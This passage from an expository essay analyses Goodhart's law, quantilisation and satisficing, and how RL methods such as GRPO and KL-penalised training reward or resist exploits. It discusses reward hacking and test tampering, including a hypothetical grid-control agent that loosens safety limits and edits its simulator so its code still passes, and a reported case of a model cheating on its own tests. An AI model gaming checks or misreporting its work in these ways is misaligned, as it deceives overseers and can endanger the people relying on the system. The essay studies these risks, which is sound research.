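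The proof also needs the hidden effects to be costs, and never benefits. Suppose half of the options bring a hidden benefit of a million and the other half a hidden harm of a million. The base distribution breaks even on average, but the top tenth by proxy score might contain only harmful options. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, worked out which strategy has the best guarantee under different assumptions about the hidden effects:

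- If the benefits have an upper limit and the harms have none, the best guarantee comes from quantilising.
- If the harms have a limit and the benefits have none, it comes either from optimising outright or from imitation, which means simply copying the base distribution.
- If neither has a limit, only imitation has any guarantee at all.

A related post, *when to use quantilization*, favours the no-limit assumption for an AI that acts on its own across all kinds of tasks, because ordinary actions can have large and distant consequences, good or bad. It leaves open whether any important real task meets Taylor's condition.

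Carey also ran a small test using three simulated games, each with a proxy that a reinforcement learner could cheat. In one, a car had to get over a hill to a finish line, but the proxy rewarded it for being far to the right, so the learner parked on the right-hand hill. In another, a robot was supposed to hop forward, but the proxy measured how far it leaned, so the learner leaned until it fell over. In the third, a pinball game, the learner trapped the ball between two bumpers to score points indefinitely, which Carey counted as cheating. Carey made the quantilisers by training networks to imitate only the top-scoring fraction of recorded human games.

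The quantilisers earned more true reward than the reinforcement learners in all three games. Only the quantiliser that copied the top 1 per cent of the hopping games clearly beat a network that imitated all the human games, and in the other two games the quantilisers did somewhat worse than that network. Pinball was the only game that met the condition for Taylor's guarantee, so the guarantee didn't predict where quantilising would help most. The theory also doesn't account for the networks being trained on only a sample of human play or copying it imperfectly.

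### How common very large errors are

In the worked example, all the danger comes from a separate group of exploits. Ordinary measurement error can also spoil a proxy, depending on how quickly large errors become rare. An error has a light tail if the chance of it exceeding a given size falls at least exponentially as that size grows, as it does on a bell curve, and a heavy tail if the chance falls more slowly.

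Pushing a flawed measure hard is harmless when the true value and an independent error both follow bell curves, as they do for the ordinary options in the worked example, but the gain is limited. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves that if the options' rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, no policy at a KL divergence of K nats from a base policy that ignores reward can raise the average reward by more than σ√(2K).

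The proof starts from a general inequality between averages under two distributions. For a bell curve, it implies that the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). For best-of-1000, the KL divergence K is 5.91 and the limit is 3.44 standard deviations, not far above the actual gain of 3.24. The same argument applies when the error follows a bell curve, so a limit on KL divergence also limits how much error the policy can select.

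Aouad and colleagues added a second limit, which depends on how much preference data the designers have. Suppose raters make M comparisons between pairs of answers, and a given answer suits a new question with probability p. The gain is then at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)), however large K is. With pM = 1000, this becomes the tighter limit at about 7.6 nats, and further pressure can only add risk. Their model assumes that the system learns nothing about answers that raters did not compare. A real reward model generalises to new answers, so the exact numbers may not carry over.

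With heavy-tailed error, hard selection can lose all of the gain. Suppose V still follows a bell curve, but the error is larger than x in size with probability 1/x², for any x from 1 upwards, and is as often positive as negative. Options that score at least 3 on the proxy have an average true value of about 0.8, compared with about 0.2 for those that score at least 10 and about 0.02 for those that score at least 100. An option that scores 100 almost always does so because of a huge error, so the score carries almost no information about its true value. This is overshoot even though no option is especially harmful, because the average true value rises at first and then falls back towards that of options picked at random.

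Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso argued in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that a penalty on KL divergence doesn't solve this problem. Under the same error distribution, an error above a million has a probability of 1 in 2 trillion. A policy that picks an option with such an error once in every 1000 choices, and otherwise behaves as before, raises the average proxy score by about 2000 but hardly changes the true value. Its KL divergence from the base distribution is only 0.02 nats, so a penalty that allows any useful change in behaviour will allow this one too.

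A KL penalty also does badly against the exploits in the worked example. A policy that maximises the average proxy score minus such a penalty multiplies each option's probability by e^(λP), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The weaker the penalty, the larger λ is. With λ = 0.05, an exploit's weight grows by a factor of e⁵, or about 148, and exploits make up 13 per cent of choices, even though the policy has moved only 0.5 nats from the base distribution. The satisficer with a threshold of 2 has moved 2.5 nats but picks an exploit only 1.3 per cent of the time, because it raises the probability of an option scoring 100 by the same factor as one scoring 2.

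### Features that the proxy leaves out

A proxy can also fail when it measures accurately, because it leaves out something people care about. Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell modelled this in 2020 by describing the world as a set of features that are all good to have more of but compete for limited resources. The true utility depends on all the features, but the proxy depends on only some of them. If an optimiser reaches the highest possible proxy score, every feature missing from the proxy ends up at its lowest possible level.

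The philosopher Neth restates the proof in *Against Proxy Optimization*. If a feature the proxy omits is still above its minimum, reducing that feature a little leaves the proxy unchanged and frees some resources. Spending those resources on a feature the proxy includes would raise the proxy, so the proxy wasn't at its maximum.

In Neth's example, the features are happiness x and beauty y, the true utility is x + y, and resources limit the two to 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, with neither allowed below zero. The world starts at x = 3 and y = 3, with a true utility of 6, and the proxy is happiness alone. Some resources are unused, so an optimiser can raise happiness to 3.58 without reducing beauty, which brings the true utility to 6.58. Raising happiness further requires reducing beauty. When happiness reaches 4, beauty is down to 2 and the true utility is back at 6. At its maximum, happiness is 4.25, beauty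 is 0 and the true utility is 4.25.

A satisficer with a happiness target of 3.5 could stop while beauty is still 3. With a target of 4.2, it would have to push beauty down to about 0.7 or lower. As in the worked example, only a low target helps. Even then, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the satisficer will preserve beauty, because it might first come across an ugly state with enough happiness.

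Driving a missing feature to its minimum isn't always a bad trade. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell added a technical condition, compactness, which in effect means that no gain in some features can make up for an unlimited loss in others. They concluded that under this condition, optimising eventually does any amount of harm, however large, provided the missing feature can fall far enough.

Neth objects that this proviso often fails. For example, if the world starts at x = 2 and y = 2, maximising happiness raises true utility from 4 to 4.25, since beauty cannot fall below zero. He also objects that compactness excludes any utility with a lower limit, though proxies can fail even when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

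Neth's replacement is a condition he calls Actual Balance. It holds when some feature missing from the proxy is above its minimum today and every possible world with that feature at its minimum would be worse than today's. The start at (3, 3) meets this condition, because the best world without beauty has a utility of only 4.25, but the start at (2, 2) does not. When the condition holds, maximising the proxy eventually leaves the world worse than it was.

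This also partly answers a general objection to talking about proxies, that human values may not add up to a single number that a proxy could stand for. Actual Balance only requires that people can rank states of the world as better or worse, even if they can't say by how much.

Neth therefore doubts that maximising a function is a good way to make decisions at all, since people can't write down their true utility and maximising any simpler function will often be self-defeating in the long run. The theorem supports this only for an optimiser that gets close to the maximum, and it gives no estimate of how soon the harm begins. Neth accepts both points and grants that using a proxy may be fine if nobody optimises it too hard. This keeps the idea of optimising a proxy, and the practical question becomes how hard to optimise it.

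Neth considers a remedy he calls "chill optimization", in which people stop pursuing a proxy once they notice that things are getting worse, and then look for a better one. This differs from satisficing because people decide when to stop by judging the true value. A satisficer can stop without that judgement, but it can't detect that its target was set too high. Neth's remedy requires someone to notice the decline in time, which is difficult when the damage is delayed or has several possible causes. If the optimiser is an AI system, it must also let people switch it off for the remedy to work.

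### Many outcomes and too little information

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that a sufficiently capable optimiser of almost any fixed goal will end in catastrophe. The paper calls a goal consequentialist if it scores only the final outcome. To define catastrophe, it compares two ways of acting in ignorance. The first is to pick a policy without knowing anything about the world or what the designers want. A robot controlled by an untrained network would just fall over, which is useless but harmless. The second is to maximise a random goal with perfect knowledge of the world. A superintelligent robot that did this might rearrange the world into something no person would want.

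The first way of acting has a much higher expected value than the second. Marklund and colleagues place a safety threshold between the two and call any expected value below the threshold catastrophic. They then ask how much information about the designers' wishes a proxy must contain for an agent that maximises it to stay above the threshold. If p is the greatest chance that a well-informed agent could bring about any particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face, the answer is

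information ≥ (1/p) × KL(Bern(V†) ‖ Bern(V̄ + σ̄/2))

Here V† is the safety threshold, Bern(x) is a coin that lands heads with probability x, and V̄ and σ̄ are the mean and standard deviation of the true reward when an agent maximises the best goal chosen in ignorance.

They also work through a simpler version in which every outcome is either safe, with a value of 1, or unsafe, with a value of 0. The term σ̄/2 then drops out, and V̄ is the share of safe outcomes. Suppose one outcome in 1000 is safe and the threshold is 0.5. The KL term is then about 4 bits, roughly enough to point to a safe outcome half the time. But the designers fix the proxy before they know which outcomes the agent can reach. If each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being reachable, the proxy has to put a safe outcome at the top of about a million different lists. That takes about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte.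 If the chance is 1 in 10¹⁵, it takes about 500 terabytes.

Marklund and colleagues illustrate the danger with a coding agent that runs an electricity grid and is rewarded for few outages and for passing simulation tests. Most outages happen because protective equipment shuts down when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent loosens the limits to reduce outages, then changes the simulator so that its code still passes, and a catastrophic blackout becomes likely. The designers could rule out this plan once they had thought of it, but there are too many such plans to list beforehand.

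The result depends heavily on the assumption that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of any other. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by grouping outcomes that have the same value. They argue that grouping may not help, because similar outcomes tend to be reachable or unreachable together. But if one large group, such as the outcomes in which the grid stays on and nobody is hurt, nearly always contains an outcome the agent can reach, then p is close to 1 for that group. The requirement in the simple version then falls from millions of bits to about 4. Whether the theorem applies to a real reward model therefore depends on how well the model generalises from its training examples to the outcomes a capable agent would seek out.

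The theorem concerns expected value, although Aouad and colleagues summarise the result as catastrophe with high probability. The theorem also assumes that the agent finds the best policy for its proxy. Marklund and colleagues note that a system whose weights are frozen after training doesn't explicitly optimise such a proxy, and they leave open when such systems are safe.

Random behaviour is safe under their conditions, as a quantiliser's base distribution needs to be. If 99.99 per cent of random policies are safe, a quantiliser that picks from the top tenth will choose an unsafe one at most 0.1 per cent of the time. Marklund and colleagues prove a similar result for an agent that maximises its proxy score minus a KL penalty. Given even a little information, some proxy and some penalty strength will make the agent do better than the best policy chosen without any. They call this Goldilocks'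 Law, but it doesn't provide a way to find that proxy or penalty strength.

### Telling a satisficer from an optimiser

The two models predict different behaviour when the proxy can go well above the target and the designers change one thing at a time. The percentages in the table come from the worked example.

| Change | Satisficer | Optimiser |
|---|---|---|
| The system meets the target with time to spare | Stops, even if a better score is within easy reach | Keeps looking until its budget runs out or a further look costs more than it is likely to gain |
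| The designers raise the target | Searches for longer and picks more exploits: 1.3% with a target of 2, 99% with a target of 6 | Behaves as before, unless its reward depends on the target |
| The designers allow more search | Behaves as before, unless it had been running out of time | Gets higher proxy scores and picks more exploits: 1% with 10 draws, 63% with 1000 |
| A cheap exploit appears that scores above honest work | Takes it only if it comes up before an acceptable honest option | Takes it on finding it, even with an acceptable honest option in hand |

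The differences largely disappear on a pass/fail test. All passing attempts score the same, so an optimiser that draws many attempts and breaks ties at random picks a random passing attempt, as does a satisficer that takes the first pass it finds. Suppose one attempt in 1000 is a cheat that always passes. If honest attempts pass one time in 50, about 5 per cent of passes will be cheats. If the test is harder and honest attempts pass one time in 100,000, about 99 per cent will be. Both models therefore predict that the system will usually cheat when cheats are more common than honest passes.

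A reader of *when to use quantilization* gave the example of teachers whose pay depends on their pupils' test scores. If pay rises with every extra mark, even good teachers have a reason to teach to the test. With a fixed pass mark, good teachers who are confident of reaching it can teach properly, and only weak teachers still gain from drilling their pupils. This assumes that the good teachers care somewhat about real learning. Similarly, an AI system that cheats on a test it couldn't otherwise pass might be either a satisficer or an optimiser. If the system already has an honest solution that meets the target and drops it for an exploit with a higher score, that is better evidence that it is an optimiser.

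## What training rewards, and why the result may not be an optimiser

Nobody programs a trained network to satisfice or optimise, so predicting which it will do has to start from what training rewards. The training algorithm is an optimiser, but the weights it finds could encode another search process, a set of heuristics, or a mix of both.

### The case for a learned optimiser

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective it represents explicitly. Getting good results isn't enough to make a system an optimiser. A bottle cap is good at holding water in a bottle, but the search for a good design was done by the person who designed it. The paper calls a network a mesa-optimiser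 if training has turned it into an optimiser.

Their main reason to expect such networks is that search copes well with variety. Count each halving of the possible policies as one bit of optimisation, and suppose training has P bits to spend. It can spend f(x) of them on building a search routine that supplies x bits every time the network runs, and the rest on tuning the network's habits. If the network will face N kinds of situation, each needing a completely different policy, training has to spread the tuning over all N. The search routine works at full strength in whichever situation comes up. Each situation therefore gets

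(P − f(x))/N + x

bits in total, and the best x is the one that makes this largest.

Suppose, for example, that P = 1000 bits, and that building a search routine that contributes x bits to each situation takes f(x) = 10x² bits. With one kind of situation, the best x is 0.05, so search is almost worthless. With 100 kinds, the best x is 5. Building the routine takes 250 bits, and each situation gets 5 bits from search and 7.5 from tuning, for a total of 12.5, compared with 10 from tuning alone. With 1000 kinds, all 1000 bits should go into search, which gives each situation 10 bits, compared with 1 from tuning alone.

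The other main argument that training could produce an optimiser is based on compression. Training tends to favour simple networks, and a search routine can be a short description of a complicated policy. A list of every turn through a long maze is longer than a procedure for getting through any maze. If training favours short descriptions strongly enough, it could produce a general maze-solver from a single maze.

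Several things make training less likely to produce a network that searches through options. Simple rules are enough for perfect play at noughts and crosses, so a network that learns the game does not need search. Developers in 2019 typically spent far more computation on training a network than on running it, which favoured working out good rules in advance, and a penalty on running time has the same effect. Training also changes a network in small steps, so it may never produce a search routine unless partial versions already improve the score. Hubinger and colleagues described their formula as a toy model and deliberately gave no examples of networks that had learned to search, because they expected the phenomenon mainly in more advanced systems. Some conditions have since become more favourable to search. Hubinger and colleagues thought search would be easier for networks that can store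 intermediate results, and today's reasoning models write out long workings before they answer.

Even if the argument succeeds, it only supports search, and satisficers search too. A maze-solver that stops at the first way out is at least as compact as one that keeps looking for the shortest route, because it doesn't have to remember the best route so far. Training will favour the second solver if shorter routes earn more reward, but not if every escape earns the same.

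The learned search may also have the wrong objective. Hubinger and colleagues imagined an agent that earns reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. It could learn to look for doors or for red things, and would earn the same reward either way. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, an agent that had learned to look for red things would navigate competently to the furniture.

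### Reward as a reinforcer

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argued against the common expectation that a very capable trained agent will pursue reward. In the training methods he considered, reward only determines which actions the algorithm makes more likely. The network need not have a concept of reward, let alone aim for it.

His example is a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. While the robot works, its network is processing information about rubbish, bins and arm movements, so each press strengthens those computations. The robot may later learn what the button does, but it has no established habit of trying to get the button pressed. If it has come to care about tidying, it has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would gradually train the robot to press the button instead of tidying.

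Turner argued that selecting agents for high reward does not show that they will end up wanting reward, because the same reasoning would show that they want whatever else goes along with it. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training selects as strongly for reaching red objects as for reaching the goal. Similarly, evolution selected people for spreading their genes, but few people make that their aim.

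Evolution also shows that an optimising process can produce a drive that stops once it is satisfied. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* gives hunger as an example, since natural selection made people care a great deal about getting enough food, which is now fairly cheap to provide. But many people eat more than is good for them, so such a drive can still stop too late.

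Textbooks contain proofs that certain learning algorithms find the policy with the highest reward. Turner pointed out that these proofs assume conditions no real agent meets. An agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself, and one that avoids an experience never learns from the reward that experience would have brought.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped to develop RLHF, disagreed in the comments. He argued that graders make mistakes, so reward will sometimes fail to match task completion during training unless developers take extraordinary care. In those cases an agent that does whatever it predicts will earn reward will outscore one that tries to do the task, and the algorithm will shift the weights towards the reward-seeking agent. The pseudonymous writer Gwern objected that the essay didn't fit programs that plan. AlphaZero, a chess and Go program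 from Google DeepMind, looks ahead through possible moves, and the further it looks, the more the actual wins and losses override its learned guesses. It will give up pieces that its learned guesses rate highly if that wins the game. Turner added a note in 2023 that limits the essay to policy-gradient methods that learn without a model of their environment.

Language models make Christiano's objection stronger. Their training text covers rewards, graders and tests, so the reasoning about reward that the rubbish robot lacked is already present when reinforcement learning begins, and can be reinforced from the start. Turner acknowledged in 2022 that he had not analysed this case. Olli Järviniemi, who reviewed the essay favourably, agreed that it isn't true by definition that agents seek reward, but still thought some forms of reward-seeking very likely. He cited Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic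 model that cheated on the tests for its own code.

Such cheating doesn't settle whether a model is a reward optimiser. Turner counted an agent as one only if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. A model that writes the expected answers into its program may simply have learned to make tests pass, and might do so even if no reward were recorded.

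Turner's argument also wouldn't imply that trained agents satisfice. He described agents that "intelligently optimize" for putting rubbish away. A robot like that could have no interest in reward and still keep clearing a desk, even of papers its owner still needs.

### Falling short of the objective

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, gave a name to the belief that training produces a model that fully achieves its objective: the objective satisfaction assumption. In their formal version, the trained model has to be the best of all conceivable functions at the task, over all the situations it will meet in use. They argued that real models almost certainly fail to meet this standard, for three reasons:

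- Approximation error: a network of limited size cannot represent the best function exactly.
- Estimation error: developers train on a sample of situations, which differs from the full range.
- Optimisation error: training stops before it finds the weights that do best on the sample.

Suppose a neural network is trained to recognise insects in photographs. The best possible program would get 2 per cent of new photographs wrong, and the best weights for this network would get 3 per cent wrong. The weights that best fit the training photographs get 8 per cent of new ones wrong, because most of the training photographs had leafy backgrounds and the network has learned to use leaves as a cue. The engineers stop training early, with weights that get 6 per cent wrong. The approximation error is then 1 percentage point (3 − 2), the estimation error is 5 (8 − 3), and the optimisation error is −2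 (6 − 8).

Of the three errors, only optimisation error can be negative, though Maier and colleagues state that none can. It can be negative because the weights that fit a sample best may not do best outside it, which is also why engineers often stop training early.

Maier and colleagues also argue that developers can't write down everything they want, so even a model that fully achieved its objective would achieve only a proxy for what they want. Recent theorems suggest that hard selection on a proxy becomes useless or harmful if the proxy's error has a heavy enough tail compared with the true value. Since nobody can state the true goal mathematically, they argue, nobody can check the tails or find in advance the point at which further optimisation starts to do harm. They consider the harmful case a plausible default for general-purpose systems. They conclude that developers need a principled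 limit on optimisation, and suggest stopping training early or restricting the size of the network.

Both remedies hold down the score that the model reaches in training. Stopping early leaves it with weights that fit the sample less well than they could, and a smaller network has fewer functions to choose from. If these remedies reduce the risk, falling short of the best score can't be a danger in itself, and the effect depends on how the model falls short:

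- Stopping short of the maximum usually makes overshoot less likely, as in Neth's example, where true utility fell only when the optimiser pushed happiness too far.
- Training on a sample makes Goodhart failure likelier, because the score on the sample becomes a second proxy. The harder training pushes on that score, the more the network relies on accidents like the leafy backgrounds.
- Limited size can work either way. A small network may have no room for an elaborate exploit, but it may also have no room for the difference between an insect and a leaf.

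The worst case is a network that misses its objective because it competently pursues another one, like the agent that looks for red things. It violates the assumption, but it optimises as forcefully as an agent that satisfies it, and towards a goal its developers never examined. A network that misses by the same margin because its habits are clumsy is much less likely to reach an extreme outcome. The three error terms can be identical in the two cases, so their size is a poor guide to the risk.

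The argument also supports a fixed limit less strongly than it seems to. An error with an unknown distribution isn't necessarily heavy-tailed, and Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems cover only particular families of distributions. If nobody can find the breaking point in advance, any given limit may be above it. Lowering the limit reduces the risk of overshoot, but also prevents some useful training if the proxy was sound. The argument gives a good reason for caution with unchecked proxies, but it doesn't show how to set the limit.

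### How a score turns into a push

Developers often train language models on mathematics and programming with group-relative methods. The best known is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The model makes several attempts at the same problem, a checker gives each a score r, and the algorithm compares each score with the rest of the group:

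advantage = (r − mean)/standard deviation

Training then makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The further the advantage is from zero, the larger the change.

If six of eight attempts pass a test that scores 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the mean score is 0.75 and the standard deviation is √(0.75 × 0.25) = 0.433. Each pass has an advantage of 0.25/0.433 = +0.58, and each failure has an advantage of −0.75/0.433 = −1.73.

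| Scores of the eight attempts | Advantage of the higher score | Advantage of the lower score |
|---|---|---|
| Eight passes | 0 | – |
| Seven passes, one failure | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| Six passes, two failures | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| Four passes, four failures | +1 | −1 |
| One pass, seven failures | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| Four at 0.97, four at 0.96 | +1 | −1 |
| One at 1.00, seven at 0.96 | +2.65 | −0.38 |

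If all eight attempts pass, every score equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. An elegant solution is reinforced no more than an ugly one, so the signal satisfices on quality in the sense that it does not reward improvement beyond passing.

Such training still optimises for reliability. A model that passes 99 per cent of the time passes all eight attempts in 92 per cent of groups, and it learns nothing from those groups. Nearly all the others contain a single failure, which receives an advantage of −2.65. Corrections become rarer as the model improves, but each is stronger than when two attempts in eight failed. The training therefore favours whatever makes a pass more certain, including extra checking, unless the developers also penalise time or length.

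Graded scores behave very differently. If four attempts score 0.96 and four score 0.97, the standard deviation is 0.005 and the advantages are −1 and +1, exactly as for four failures and four passes. The division removes the scale, so a difference of one hundredth produces as strong a push as the difference between success and failure. As long as the scores in a group differ at all, the push doesn't fade. (Many programs add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, which weakens the push slightly when the differences are very small.)

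Some variants drop the division. Dr. GRPO uses the difference from the group's mean, and RLOO, an older method, uses the difference from the mean of the other attempts. With Dr. GRPO, the advantages for scores of 0.96 and 0.97 are −0.005 and +0.005, a hundredth of the size they would be for four failures and four passes. DAPO keeps the division but discards groups in which every attempt passes or every attempt fails.

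Without the division, the push toward higher scores weakens when attempts score alike, whether they are good or bad. Scores of 0.06 and 0.07, for example, also give advantages of −0.005 and +0.005. Dropping the division therefore doesn't create an aspiration level. Only a threshold in the score itself can make the push stop once an attempt is good enough.

### Exploits that pass

An exploit that fools a pass/fail checker gets the same advantage as an honest pass. If one of eight attempts is an exploit and all eight pass, every advantage is zero, so training makes the exploit neither more nor less common.

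This changes when honest work sometimes fails. Suppose a group consists of one exploit that passes and seven honest attempts, two of which fail. The exploit's advantage is +0.58. Advantages in a group add up to zero, so the honest attempts average −0.08. Training then favours the exploit because it passes more reliably than honest work. If all seven honest attempts fail, the exploit's advantage is +2.65, the largest possible in a group of eight.

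Pass/fail training therefore encourages cheating mainly on problems that the model can't yet solve reliably, while a graded score encourages it on easy problems as well. If seven honest solutions score a nearly perfect 0.96 and an exploit scores 1.00, the exploit again has an advantage of +2.65.

A zero advantage on easy problems gives only limited protection against test tampering, because the model uses the same weights for easy and hard problems. If it learns to tamper with tests it couldn't otherwise pass, it may start tampering on easy problems too.

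### What the KL penalty changes

The KL penalty in RLHF discourages drift from the base policy π₀, the model as it was before reinforcement learning. With π for the new policy and β for the strength of the penalty, training tries to maximise

J(π) = Σ π(x) r(x) − β KL(π‖π₀)

where the sum runs over all possible answers x. The best policy has a simple form.

1. Let Z = Σ π₀(x) e^(r(x)/β), and define π\*(x) = π₀(x) e^(r(x)/β)/Z. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.
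2. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(x) = β log(π\*(x)/π₀(x)) + β log Z.
3. Put this into J(π). The terms in π₀ cancel, leaving J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π\*).
4. Z doesn't depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only for identical distributions. So J(π) is largest when π = π\*.

The best policy is thus the base policy times e^(r/β), rescaled. For any two answers a and b,

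π\*(a)/π\*(b) = π₀(a)/π₀(b) × e^((r(a) − r(b))/β)

For a given β, how much the penalised policy changes the base policy's odds between two answers depends only on the difference in their scores. With β = 0.2, scoring one point higher multiplies an answer's odds relative to the other by e⁵, or about 148, whether the scores are 0 and 1 or 100 and 101. A satisficer that draws from the base policy would not change the odds between two acceptable answers. The penalised policy has no score above which it stops favouring better-scoring answers. It is a softened optimiser, because it doesn't put all its probability on the highest-scoring answer, and it approaches an ordinary optimiser as β shrinks towards zero.

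A threshold in the reward changes the result of training. Suppose 80 per cent of the base policy's answers are poor and score 0, 19.9 per cent are good and score 1, and 0.1 per cent are exploits. The table compares a graded reward, which gives exploits a score of 2, with a pass/fail reward, which gives them 1, the same as good answers.

| β | Share of exploits, graded reward | Share of exploits, pass/fail reward |
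|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.3% |
| 0.2 | 42% | 0.5% |
| 0.1 | 99% | 0.5% |

With the pass/fail reward, exploits never exceed 0.5 per cent of the optimal policy's answers, which is their share of the base policy's passing answers. A satisficer that drew answers from the base policy until one passed would also pick exploits 0.5 per cent of the time. The optimal policy comes to resemble a satisficer here because the reward has only two values. The penalty only controls how often the policy still gives a failing answer.

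The formula describes the answers a network would give at the training optimum, and a network could produce them without computing r or Z or searching through alternatives. Training may also fall short of this optimum, and some recent recipes for checkable tasks, including DAPO, leave out the penalty.

### Which motives fit the same score

Training scores a network's behaviour, so it affects the network's motives only through the behaviour they produce. Redwood Research's "behavioral selection model" of December 2025 is based on this point, and predicts that training will favour patterns of thought that lead to behaviour that gets those patterns selected. An AI that wants reward can meet this condition, as can one with a collection of habits or one with an almost arbitrary long-term goal that does well in training for strategic reasons. A satisficer and an optimiser that pass a test equally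 often receive the same score. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* stresses that motives which look alike in training can lead to radically different results in use. It also concedes that the model leaves out an important influence, an AI's own reflection on what it wants.

*What goals will AIs have?* (2025) considers an imagined future agent that has had extensive reinforcement learning on varied tasks, most of them graded automatically. The agent might adopt the goals in its written instructions, the goals its developers intended, or a distorted version of either. It might aim for reward, or for something that usually accompanied reward during training, such as knowledge or power. It might also have a mixture of these goals.

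Training can distort an agent's goals in ways that are easy to overlook. Suppose the instructions tell the agent always to be honest, but the graders give higher marks for finished tasks and can't always detect a misleading answer. The agent might keep honesty as a goal but interpret it loosely enough to allow misleading statements that are technically true. Training would favour that interpretation even if the agent never thought about marks.

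The argument for reward-seeking in *What goals will AIs have?*, which is close to Christiano's, is that any other goal will sometimes lower the agent's reward, and training will then adjust the agent until it cares more about reward. The post also lists objections. Conflicts between the goal and reward may be too rare to matter in a finite amount of training, and few people are obsessed with their own reinforcement. Alert developers could also set traps in which an obviously forbidden act earns a high reward, and see whether the agent commits it.

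The strength of this argument may depend on how varied the training tasks are. Turner had already allowed that on a broad curriculum, many tasks might reinforce thoughts about reward, while a habit suited to one task is reinforced only by that task. If 100 tasks each come up ten times, a habit that helps with one of them can be reinforced ten times, and a habit of working out what the grader wants can be reinforced up to 1000 times. *Physics of RL* (2026) explores this idea in a mathematical toy model. In the model, the less likely reward-seeking reasoning is at the start, the more varied the tasks have to be for it to take over. The boundary between where it takes over and where it doesn't is roughly a straight line when both quantities are plotted on logarithmic scales. This resembles the case that Hubinger and colleagues made for search and has the same weakness, since nobody knows how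 closely the toy model matches the training of a large network.

The strategies a model tries first may matter as much. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes a rich-get-richer effect, in which the solution training settles on depends on where the model starts exploring. To see how strong this effect can be, suppose a model solves a problem honestly 10 per cent of the time, uses an exploit 1 per cent of the time and otherwise fails, and that both the honest method and the exploit always pass. The policy has one adjustable number for each of the three strategies, and the algorithm performs gradient ascent on the average reward in very small steps.

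The algorithm adjusts each strategy's number in proportion to how often the model uses that strategy, so the honest method's number initially rises ten times as fast as the exploit's. By the time failures have fallen to 1 per cent, honest passes outnumber exploits by about 250 to 1, whereas the KL-penalised optimum would have kept the ratio at 10 to 1. If the starting frequencies were reversed, with the same test and reward, exploits would outnumber honest passes by the same margin. Developers who want the honest method to prevail therefore need to make it more common than the exploit before reinforcement learning begins.

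## Experiments that push harder on a learned reward

To observe overshoot, researchers have to increase the optimisation pressure on a proxy step by step and measure the true value each time. For a chatbot, the true value depends on what people think of its answers, and paying people to judge enough answers at every step would cost too much. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a second reward model in place of the people. Much of the later work copies this design.

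### A model in place of people

The researchers began with a reward model of 6 billion weights that OpenAI had trained on human preferences. They called it the gold model and treated its scores as the true value. A language model with 1.2 billion weights answered a wide range of written instructions, and the researchers used the gold model's scores to label the better answer in each pair. They trained proxy reward models, ranging from 3 million to 3 billion weights, on 90,000 of these labelled pairs. They then optimised each proxy's score increasingly hard, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and recorded how the gold score changed.

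One question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Given ten answers, a proxy with 12 million weights scored "a sponge" highest. Given 100, it scored an answer about a tornado highest, and the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. Given 30,000, it scored an answer about a pothole highest. The gold model gave the pothole answer 0.55, slightly more than the sponge, so its scores are imperfect too.

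Results for a single question vary erratically like this, but averages over many questions follow smooth curves. The gold score rises to a peak and then falls, while the proxy score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues described the curves using d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. R is the average gold score minus the starting policy's average, and α and β are numbers fitted to each proxy. This β is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty. We find each peak by setting the slope of the curve to zero.

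| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted curve R(d) | d(α − βd) | d(α − β log d) |
| Slope | α − 2βd | α − β − β log d |
| Distance d at the peak | α/(2β) | e^(α/β − 1) |
| Gold score at the peak | α²/(4β) | βe^(α/β − 1) |
| KL divergence at which the whole gain has gone | 4 times that at the peak | 7.4 times that at the peak |

Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25 for best-of-n. The gold score then peaks at d = 2, which is 4 nats or about 150 draws, and the whole gain has gone by 16 nats. For reinforcement learning with α = 1 and β = 0.5, the peak comes at 7.4 nats and the gain lasts until 55. (A caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the highest gold score for best-of-n, but that is the distance at which the score peaks.)

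Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws, about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the gold scores for up to 60,000 draws, about 10 nats. Their formula for reinforcement learning can't be right near the start of training, where its slope is infinite, but it fitted better than the alternatives they tried.

### What moves the peak

Larger proxies could be optimised further before the gold score began to fall. For reinforcement learning, one value of α fitted proxies of every size, while β fell steadily as the proxies grew. A small fall in β has a large effect because the peak depends on it exponentially. If α is 1, reducing β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7.4 nats to 20 and raises the gold score there from 1.36 to 1.79.

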